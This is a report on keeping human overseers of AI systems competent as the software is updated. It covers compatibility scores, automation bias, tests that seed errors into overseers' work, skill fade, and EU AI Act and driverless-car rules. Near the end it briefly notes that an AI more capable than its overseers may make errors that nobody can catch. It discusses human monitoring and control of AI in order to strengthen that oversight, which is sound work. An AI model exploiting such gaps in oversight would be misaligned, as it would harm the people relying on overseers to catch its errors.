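A larger comparison, *Perioperative Outcomes of Robotic Radical Prostatectomy with Hugo RAS versus daVinci*, matched 99 patients on each robot and concluded that surgeons with da Vinci experience could switch safely, although longer follow-up was still needed. A 2024 review, *Medtronic's Hugo robotic surgery system for robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, cites two studies in which experienced surgeons adapted in fewer than ten operations. Most of this evidence comes from specialists, and Antonelli, Veccia and colleagues (2024) warn in *Intraoperative Performance of DaVinci Versus Hugo RAS During Radical Prostatectomy* that less experienced surgeons may not do as well.

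### Drivers whose cars change overnight

Driver assistance resembles AI oversight more than surgery does, because the car steers or brakes while the driver watches and must be ready to take over. Manufacturers can also change how the car behaves by sending it new software.

Jimin Kim's University of Iowa dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (2024), found that drivers had an easier time understanding a new system where its features were consistent with the old one than where they were not. Kim also found that confidence was a poor guide to understanding. Drivers who had tried a collision-warning system were more confident than those who had not, but they did not understand it better. Drivers who had tried a system that helped control the car understood it better but were not necessarily more confident. An employer that asks its overseers whether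 they feel ready for an update could therefore get a misleading answer.

The St. Louis American's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, a promotional article about Toyota's work with a university, suggests that drivers don't necessarily need education about updates to features that require no action from them, such as automatic emergency braking. That may be true for using the feature, but an overseer also needs to know when the system will fail to act, and an update can change that without giving her anything new to operate.

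Everyday use teaches people only part of what they need to know about a system. AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) describes a study of 39 experienced drivers who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Researchers tested their understanding at the start and five more times over six months. According to the AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, the drivers ended up knowing more than a group with only nominal training but less than a highly trained group.

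More knowledge may not lead to better decisions. Yiqi Zhang and Ruby Kim found in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* that training improved drivers' understanding of driver assistance, but their evidence on decision-making was inconclusive. A written test after an AI update might likewise show that an overseer knows what changed, but not that she would catch more errors.

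### Measuring how much an update disrupts its users

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the compatibility score that Hatherley later discussed. Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues extended the idea to what users have learned about when to trust a system. An update is fully compatible if the new version gets right every case that the old one got right, so anyone who knew when to trust the old version can safely go on as before. Few updates achieve this, so the score is the share of those cases that the new version also gets right.

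Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, including 72 of the original 80.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 72 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 |

The score is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. The new version makes half as many errors, but eight of its ten errors occur in cases where users had learned to trust the system.

To test how such updates affect people, the researchers built an online game. A shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), also describes it. Paid players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the answer worked out for them, which was always right but earned nothing. A player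 who accepted all of Marvin's advice could expect to break even. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, which might be on blue squares, for example.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some players, its pattern of errors stayed the same. For others, the pattern narrowed, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and this compatible update raised their scores. For a third group, Marvin began making errors on objects it had previously judged correctly, and these players did worse than people whose Marvin had never improved.

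This is direct evidence about a simple form of oversight, accepting or rejecting advice. The researchers made the correct answers random so that nobody could become an expert in the task itself. The game therefore isolates knowledge of the AI's failures, but it probably exaggerates the effect on a radiologist, who can also look at the image and disagree.

In another way, it may be too optimistic. The players' performance stabilised again after the update, but they learned after every round whether they had been right. A radiologist may not learn for a year or more that she missed a cancer, so she could take much longer to adjust.

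Bansal and colleagues also tested the compatibility score on real data about reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. They trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacements were always more accurate overall, but their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, which involved hospital deaths, the new model got wrong 60 per cent of the cases the old one had got right. Product updates may be much less disruptive than this change in training data. Transpara's update, for example, scored far higher.

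Developers can make an update more compatible by changing what they train the model to minimise. The usual quantity is a loss, L, which grows as the model makes worse predictions. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

New loss = L + λD

D is the loss on only the cases the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility while giving up little accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more.

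Later researchers have worked mostly on models rather than the people who use them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) weights the penalty towards the cases each user sees. In one set of tests, its best variants improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7 per cent on average, but the results varied widely. The "users" were groups in a dataset, such as husbands and wives. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple found similar new errors after updates to language models, and reduced them by up to 40 per cent with a different training method.

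The score has limits as a basis for retraining people. It weights every case equally, so a misread scan that delays cancer treatment counts the same as one that leads to an unnecessary phone call. It also requires a single right answer for each case, so it works poorly for agents that can complete a job in several acceptable ways.

### People who move between generative models

*As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (2024), by Eaman Jahani, Benjamin Manning and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether prompting skill carries over to a better model. The researchers asked nearly 1,900 people to reproduce a picture using an image generator. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with software that rewrote their prompts. People using DALL-E 3 did better. The researchers then ran the same prompts through both models and found that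 about half the gain came from the model and half from people writing prompts that suited it.

So old prompts probably benefit from a better model, but users have to adapt to get its full value. The experiment compared different people on different models and did not follow anyone through an upgrade. It also tested how well people use a model, rather than how well they oversee one. An overseer who misses an error may see nothing wrong, whereas a person who writes a poor prompt sees a disappointing picture and tries again.

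There seems to be no good direct evidence on whether skill at finding a language model's errors carries over to the next version. Whether it does probably depends on how the person finds them. A lawyer who opens every case an AI cites can do the same with any model, and a general course could teach that habit. But a lawyer who recognises invented cases by their odd formatting is relying on known flaws, and may lose that ability when a new model formats the cases properly.

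No published study appears to have measured how many of a real AI system's errors the same professionals catch before and after an update, which would be the most useful evidence. The current evidence that updates damage oversight comes from an online game with an artificial task and from other kinds of equipment.

### Whether a better version makes old knowledge harmless

One objection is that an overseer's outdated beliefs about where the tool fails matter little if each version is more reliable than the last. The new version would fail less often, so fewer people would be harmed.

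Whether that is true depends on how she was using the old version. The earlier example of 100 cases, with the payments from Bansal and colleagues' game, illustrates this.

| How the user decides | Errors accepted, old version | Errors accepted, new version | Earnings, old version | Earnings, new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 20 | 10 | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Accepts only the 80 cases the old version got right | 0 | 8 | $3.20 | $1.60 |
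| Accepts only the 90 cases the new version gets right | Does not apply | 0 | Does not apply | $3.60 |

The update helps someone who accepts every answer, because it halves the number of errors, but it hurts the careful user who knew exactly when to trust the old version. She goes from accepting no errors to accepting eight, and her earnings halve. She would now do better to accept every answer, and better still to learn where the new version fails. Real users never know a tool this perfectly, so most would lose less than she does, and someone who independently checks every case would lose nothing.

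The objection becomes stronger as the new version improves. If the new version were right on 99 of the 100 cases and its one error fell among the 80 she trusted, she would earn $3.00, almost as much as before. Relying on her old knowledge would do little harm, though she would waste time checking 20 cases that no longer needed it. But this assumes that an error costs only four times as much as a correct answer earns. If that one error cost $4, it would wipe out everything she had earned. With a misdirected payment or a missed cancer, the harm from a single error could matter more than the average result.

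A more reliable version also gives an overseer fewer chances to learn where it fails. In the first 75 rounds of the game, Marvin made about 15 errors, enough for players to see a pattern. If a version made only about one error in 100 cases, its overseer might work for months before seeing enough errors to know what to look for.

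## How to test an overseer, and how often

When an AI tool rarely makes mistakes, an employer may need months to find out whether the tool's overseer catches them. A week of watching her work would mostly show that she accepts correct outputs. To find out sooner, the employer has to insert errors deliberately and decide what counts as a good score.

### What to measure

An overseer who accepts or rejects one output at a time can accept a good output, reject a bad one, accept a bad one or reject a good one. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the same four outcomes to airport security officers.

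| | She rejects the output | She accepts the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| The output is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

An overseer's hit rate is the share of faulty outputs she rejects, or hits ÷ (hits + misses). Her false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs she rejects, or false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct acceptances). An employer needs both, because an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate.

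False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the outputs of an AI that assesses teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct outputs. Suppose an overseer with those rates reviewed 1,000 outputs, 10 of them faulty. She would reject about 4 of the faulty ones and 99 of the sound ones, and her colleagues would soon stop taking her objections seriously.

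People may also reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0 per cent among the public and 3.9 per cent among the cadets. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, and the cadets were no better than the public at avoiding it. An exam that counted only missed AI errors would therefore have overstated the cadets' ability as overseers.

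Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for oversight. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, which means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. The third is synergy, which means relying on the system only where that is warranted, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone. A test of handover needs to be timed. If an accounts clerk spots a misdirected payment an hour after the bank has sent it, the examiner should record a miss.

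### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight works. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. With empirical testing, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the decisions that need overriding.

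A checklist is inexpensive, but an organisation could tick every box and still have overseers who catch no errors. Auditors could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills and the length of her shifts. Empirical testing measures whether overseers catch errors, but it requires people who can run and interpret experiments. Reliable conclusions often need several studies, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Small businesses would find such testing especially hard.

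Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss an overseer who clearly passes the checklist but can't do the job. Dividing the work by subject would be better. An inspector can check that the stop button works and that the overseer has the authority to press it, but only a performance test can show whether she knows when to press it.

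Some errors are hard to test for by either method. An examiner who plants a fault has to know the right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so two examiners could disagree about whether a hiring tool's shortlist was faulty.

### Seeded errors in airport screening

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Real bombs and guns in cabin baggage are so rare that officers get almost no practice at finding them. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The officer learns whether she found it, and the airport records her hit rate.

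Many countries require airports to use software that inserts fake threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags. At many airports, under EU rules, an officer whose hit rate on these images falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before she can screen bags again. Her credential therefore depends on her performance during ordinary shifts.

A seeded threat is a fair test only if it looks real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of the airport's seeded images. The officers found visible flaws in 24 per cent, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged that 26 per cent showed something no attacker would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. In all, 34 per cent had at least one of these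 problems.

Officers at that airport caught 88 per cent of seeded threats. The figure probably overstates how many real weapons they would find, because an officer can learn to recognise the software's mistakes in the seeded images. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic. That seems right if the purpose is to give officers practice and find the weakest performers, but less so if it is to estimate how safe the checkpoint is.

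Flaws were also much more common when the software put a threat among loose items in a tray (65 per cent of images) than when it put the threat in a bag (8 per cent). A careful designer could therefore make the test much more realistic without abandoning it.

The researchers also measured how difficult each stored threat was, by dividing the number of times officers at the airport missed it in a year by the number of times the software showed it (376 on average). A hospital group could do the same with seeded AI errors, so that a radiologist would not look worse than her colleagues just because she got harder ones.

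Seeding errors is harder in AI oversight than in baggage screening, where a fake gun in an X-ray image harms nobody. A false score on a real patient's mammogram must be removed before anyone acts on it. Seeded errors can also become outdated, because an AI system's errors can change with every update, while guns look much the same from year to year. The best source is probably a collection of real errors from the installed version, but nobody has one on the day an update arrives.

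### Why people miss rare faults

Officers miss more threats when threats are rare, mainly because they become less willing to call anything a threat. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, which it measures as d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An overseer with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent has a d′ of about 2.6. If months of sound outputs make her reluctant to object, her hit rate could fall to 61 per cent and her false-alarm rate to about 1 per cent with no change in d′. She would then miss about four times as many faults, even though she could still tell faulty outputs from sound ones as well as before.

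An exam in which half the cases are faulty could therefore record the 90 per cent, even though she performs at the 61 per cent with her patients. Seeding a few errors into ordinary work avoids most of this problem, because it tests her under her normal working conditions.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling cases. As targets became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell. In one of its studies, people missed more than half the targets when targets made up 10 per cent of cases. Taking a majority vote among more people then made the result worse, because most of the voters were usually wrong. If three overseers each catch 45 per cent of faults independently, a majority of them will catch only about 43 per cent. If any one of them can stop the output, they will catch about 83 per cent, but they will also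 raise more false alarms.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose an overseer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors. Her score is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true hit rate runs from roughly 68 to 99 per cent, so she may miss almost no errors or about three in ten.

To separate a person who catches 90 per cent from one who catches 80 per cent, an examiner needs about 83 seeded errors. This assumes that the examiner accepts a 5 per cent chance of passing the 80 per cent catcher and wants an 80 per cent chance of passing the 90 per cent catcher. Those choices give the values 1.645 and 0.842 in the standard formula:

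n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 83

The pass mark would be 73. The table compares that test with one that has 20 errors and a pass mark of 18.

| True hit rate | Chance of passing with 20 errors | Chance of passing with 83 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Less than 1% | Almost none |
| 80% | 21% | 4% |
| 90% | 68% | 79% |

The short test is good enough to keep out someone who misses 40 per cent of faults, but it is a poor basis for revoking a competent radiologist's credential, since it would fail nearly a third of those who catch 90 per cent.

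If 1 per cent of outputs were faulty, a test without seeding would need about 8,300 live cases to include 83 faults. A radiologist who reads 50 examinations a day would need 166 working days to read that many, and someone would then have to work out which outputs were wrong. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If 30 of the 83 were variations on one mistake, such as an agent misreading credit notes, the test would reveal less than one with 83 independent errors.

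### Whether training reduces automation bias

A randomised study of 40 clinicians reading knee MRI scans is a good guide to what an overseer's test might find. Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, once with AI and once without, with a 14-day break in between. AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but the study attributed 45.5 per cent of the AI-assisted errors to automation bias.

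The 45.5 per cent is a share of only 290 errors, which the clinicians made in 8,000 readings with AI. In 132 of them, a clinician who had been right alone changed to the AI's wrong answer. With the AI's help, clinicians also corrected 833 diagnoses they had got wrong alone, more than six times as many. But an overseer's job is to catch the cases where the AI is wrong, and the published proportions imply that the clinicians' accuracy on those cases fell from about 77 per cent alone to 67 per cent with AI.

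Before the test, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the tool was, showed them examples of its correct and incorrect diagnoses, and warned them not to rely on it completely. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the tool had misled them.

Experiments with mammograms found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. In another study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers'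 median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed a cancer, and they spent less time looking at its location.

These numbers may be too pessimistic for ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when researchers gave experts a task from their own jobs. Many of the studies with strong effects used paid online participants who had little reason to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

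Few trials have tested whether training helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. In mid-2025, researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, while the rest received unaltered advice. The first group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 84.9 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, but substantial automation bias remained after 20 hours of general training.

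Training students has had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study in which a short course did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Warnings alone may help even less. In a randomised trial described in *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, telling medical students that ChatGPT could be wrong did not meaningfully change their diagnoses, possibly because they already gave its advice little weight.

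A system-specific credential would require repeated practice on one system's real mistakes, with feedback after each one. None of these trials appears to have tested that kind of training, though airport officers get something close to it. The disappointing results for general courses are a reason to try it, but not evidence that it works.

Changing the tool may help as much as training the person. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which adding explanations to AI output cut junior radiologists' rate of automation bias from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent, though even the most experienced readers went wrong in about one manipulated case in six. In the knee MRI study, hiding the AI's answer whenever it was more likely to mislead than to correct would have reduced automation bias by an estimated 41.7 per cent, based on the clinicians' existing answers and not a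 new trial.

### How skills fade

An overseer who passes a test today may not pass it in a year. A 1998 review of experiments on skill decay found that people who had not practised for more than a year performed, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training. Skill declined more on mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical ones. This is discouraging because oversight is mostly mental, but the finding applies to people who stop practising altogether. Most overseers keep doing part of the job while the AI takes over the rest.

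In a 2014 study, NASA researchers put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they had rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. An AI overseer's work is closer to these tasks than to hand-flying.

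*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) recommends that doctors copy some of aviation's remedies. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload low, and EU rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Doctors could likewise read a minimum number of cases without AI, practise in simulations where the AI fails, and occasionally lose access to it without warning.

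The evidence that doctors lose skill is less settled than many accounts suggest. In a Polish study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced a tool that highlights polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

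In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Among experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and other factors.

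The two studies are compatible. The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI for other patients, although Ong and colleagues describe the result as what happened after doctors lost their AI assistant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but their study was too small to rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

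The temporary effect is what matters for an overseer, because she works with the AI every day. She can catch a polyp the tool missed only if she can still find polyps by herself. A periodic test should therefore include some cases without AI.

### Whether recertifying doctors improves care

American doctors provide some of the best evidence on periodic retesting. In 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine began issuing certificates that expired after ten years instead of lasting for life. Doctors who already had a lifetime certificate kept it, so researchers could compare doctors of similar age who did and did not have to recertify.

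The benefits of requiring doctors to recertify were hard to find. A 2014 study of Medicare patients found that the requirement had no significant effect on hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, although costs grew slightly more slowly among patients whose doctors had to recertify. Another 2014 study, at four hospitals for military veterans, found no difference on ten measures of primary care between doctors who had to recertify and those who didn't. Later research found that internists who kept up their certification did somewhat better on measures such as testing patients with diabetes, but doctors who choose to keep it up may be more conscientious to begin with.

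This evidence is weak support for retesting overseers on general knowledge, especially as recertification takes doctors' time and money. It is less relevant to a test of the work itself, because the medical board's exam covered a whole specialty and a doctor could pass it without anyone seeing her treat a patient. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme is a closer model, because it regularly measures how accurately its staff grade images of the retina. Ong and colleagues give it as a rare example of such testing in medicine, though they cite no evidence of how much the testing improves patients' health.

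### When to test again

Langer and colleagues leave open how often organisations should test, and whether an update or a change of staff should trigger a test. Testing on a fixed date is the simplest rule. Everyone can plan for it, and it detects the slow loss of skills, but it doesn't take updates into account. A company that adopted Anthropic's releases as they came out and tested its overseers every June would have used Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between one test and the next.

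Testing after each update deals with that problem, but with a new version every ten or twelve weeks, an exam with 83 seeded errors would take up much of the overseer's working time. A shorter test could concentrate on cases where the old and new versions disagree, such as the 11 Norwegian cancers that lost their top score. It would show whether she had noticed what changed, but would not measure her overall hit rate precisely. It also would not help an overseer whose attention had slipped while the software stayed the same.

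Continuous seeding tests attention best. At two seeded errors a week, an employer would collect 83 results on each overseer in about ten months. That is slow for judging one person on one version, because the vendor may have released several new versions by then. A department of ten would collect 83 results in about a month, which is enough for the manager to judge whether the staff as a group were coping with an update.

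Ong and colleagues suggest a method that takes fewer resources, which is to monitor how often overseers agree with the AI. Rising agreement may mean that the AI has improved or that its overseers have stopped checking its work. Seeding errors can show which explanation is right.

Each check should match the reason a skill fades. The ability to work without AI fades with time, so an unaided exam every year or two suits it. Knowledge of the system's failures goes out of date when an update changes them, so a short test should follow each such update. Test cases seeded into normal shifts can check attention, and a run of misses can trigger a full exam early. No study has compared this arrangement with a simple annual test, so the intervals are guesses.

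### Tasks that nobody can oversee

Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that some oversight may be beyond any person, however well trained, and warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A credential could make matters worse, because a hospital might cite its staff's certificates as proof that its AI was under control.

A test can guard against poor oversight only if everyone can fail it. If an examiner sets the pass mark at the average score, about half the staff will pass even if they catch very little. The mark must instead depend on how much harm the organisation can accept. Suppose a hospital's agent makes 10,000 payments a month, 100 of them are faulty, and the hospital can tolerate five getting through. Its clerks must then catch 95 per cent of the faulty payments. If the best clerks catch 70 per cent after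 thorough training, 30 faulty payments will get through every month. More exams won't close that gap, so the hospital has to slow the agent down, restrict what it can pay or stop using it.

The test must also run at the pace of the job. A clerk who catches 95 per cent of faults with two minutes for each invoice may catch far fewer with ten seconds, so a credential earned at the slower pace would mislead an employer about her performance at the faster one. The certificate should therefore state the workload, the version of the AI system and the kinds of fault on which she passed.

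A test can't show whether an overseer would catch faults that the examiners themselves can't recognise. An AI system that is better than its overseers at a task may make mistakes that no one in the organisation would identify. The organisation needs other protection against these, such as a second system that checks the first by a different method, or a limit on how much damage the AI can do before anyone notices a problem.

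## What existing rules ask of people who supervise AI and driverless vehicles

The European Union's AI Act requires overseers of some AI systems to be able to understand the particular system they oversee, but it doesn't require them to pass an examination or hold a certificate. Rules for driverless vehicles and drones specify more exactly who may supervise a machine remotely, but they differ on whether the person or the company should hold the permission.

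### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in products such as medical devices, and AI for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
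- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

A general course on AI would not meet this standard by itself, because a radiologist could pass one and still not know where Transpara tends to fail or what its scores mean. But Article 14 regulates the product. A provider can comply by supplying clear instructions, a readable display and a stop button, and the hospital then decides whether a particular radiologist learns to use them.

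Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. The deployer may organise its own staff and resources, so a hospital could rely on an examination, the vendor's course or a senior colleague's judgement. Neither article mentions a certificate, a pass mark or an expiry date.

The Act also doesn't list updates as a reason for retraining. But a hospital would arguably breach Article 26 if an update made its radiologists' knowledge of the tool outdated, even if the update was too small to count as a substantial modification.

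The strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd on camera. Two competent, trained people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but neither needs a certificate. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, border and asylum work.

### Why the duties are hard to enforce

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, calls Article 14 a capability standard and argues that the procedures an inspector can observe, such as assigning and training an overseer, are a poor proxy for it. It also cites draft Commission guidelines under which adding a human reviewer who can't overturn the result doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class.

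Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find a similar difficulty with automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of this bias, but it divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers, and its provisions on the bias are hard to enforce. A regulator could ask for the kind of performance test that Langer and colleagues describe, but the Act doesn't prescribe one.

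Sometimes the provider doesn't know the system's limitations either. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a hypothetical hiring tool built on another company's language model (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). The tool's provider must comply with the high-risk rules but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, which may make it hard for the employer's recruiters to oversee the tool.

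### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, did not change the five abilities in Article 14 or the competence duty in Article 26, but it weakened Article 4, which covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required companies to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union explained that strict obligations did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones. That concern is reasonable for a rule that covers every office using a chatbot, but an accounts clerk who approves an AI agent's payments probably has no other protection under the Act, because processing invoices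 is not on its list of high-risk uses.

The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses (Annex III) | A tool that ranks job applicants | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | An AI medical device | August 2, 2028 |

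Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer using an old recruitment tool could therefore have no duty under Article 26 in 2028, but acquire one when the vendor redesigns the tool. This gives the employer and the vendor a reason to delay a major update. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

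By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because sector laws, such as those on medical devices, already give equal protection. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still need competent overseers even if the Commission relaxed the design rules for its tools.

The reverse could happen with machinery, which the amendments moved out of the Act's main regime. New machinery rules must reflect Article 14, but they don't have to reflect Article 26. A factory's duty to put competent people in charge of an AI-controlled press will have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

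One change is a list of AI types for the bodies that assess products. It separates, for example, systems that process images from generative AI and from emerging technologies such as agents. An assessment body must specify which types it is applying to assess, so that its approval matches its competence. The EU has no similar scheme for overseers, but the list could be a starting point for credentials that cover a class of systems. However, its categories are so broad that a mammography tool and a factory camera could both fall under "image and video".

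### Draft standards and voluntary guidance

European standards bodies are writing technical standards to add detail to the Act's general wording. Companies that follow a standard the EU has formally adopted for this purpose are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published practical advice on human oversight to use in the meantime.

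DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, goes further than Article 14 in several places. It has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, overload, reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, and testing for automation bias. It also distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and later review, which need different skills. Public consultation on the draft ran until October 7, 2026, according to DIN.

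The draft has a clause on training material for overseers in general, but its clause on competency requirements covers only people who review biometric matches. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The draft is therefore more likely to improve products and their instructions than to create a personal credential.

ISO/IEC's draft *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) offers guidance to organisations of every type but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* would set requirements for organisations that run AI systems, but it is at an early stage.

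Standards bodies sometimes write competence requirements for individuals. The European draft *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) includes a clause on how a person demonstrates competence. Oddly, AI ethicists may get a personal competence standard before the people who can stop an AI system do.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to recommending a system-specific credential. MAP 3.4 in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for making operators proficient with an AI system's performance and trustworthiness, along with any relevant certifications. NIST's playbook for the framework suggests developing certification procedures for operating a system in a defined context of use. A hospital could use this to certify radiologists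 on Transpara in its own screening programme. But the framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark or renewal period.

### Supervising driverless cars from a distance

People who supervise driverless cars work as either remote drivers or remote assistants. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance, and mainly needs driving skill and a feel for the delay in the video link. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it gets stuck, such as confirming that it may go around a parked lorry, but the car still does the driving. The assistant needs to know how the car interprets a scene and why it may have misread one.

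Germany changed its road traffic law in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Each car needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off its automated driving and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. Under a 2022 ordinance, the supervisor needs a driving licence and a technical qualification in a field such as mechanical or automotive engineering. The supervisor also needs training on the vehicle, and the manufacturer must offer that training. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks.

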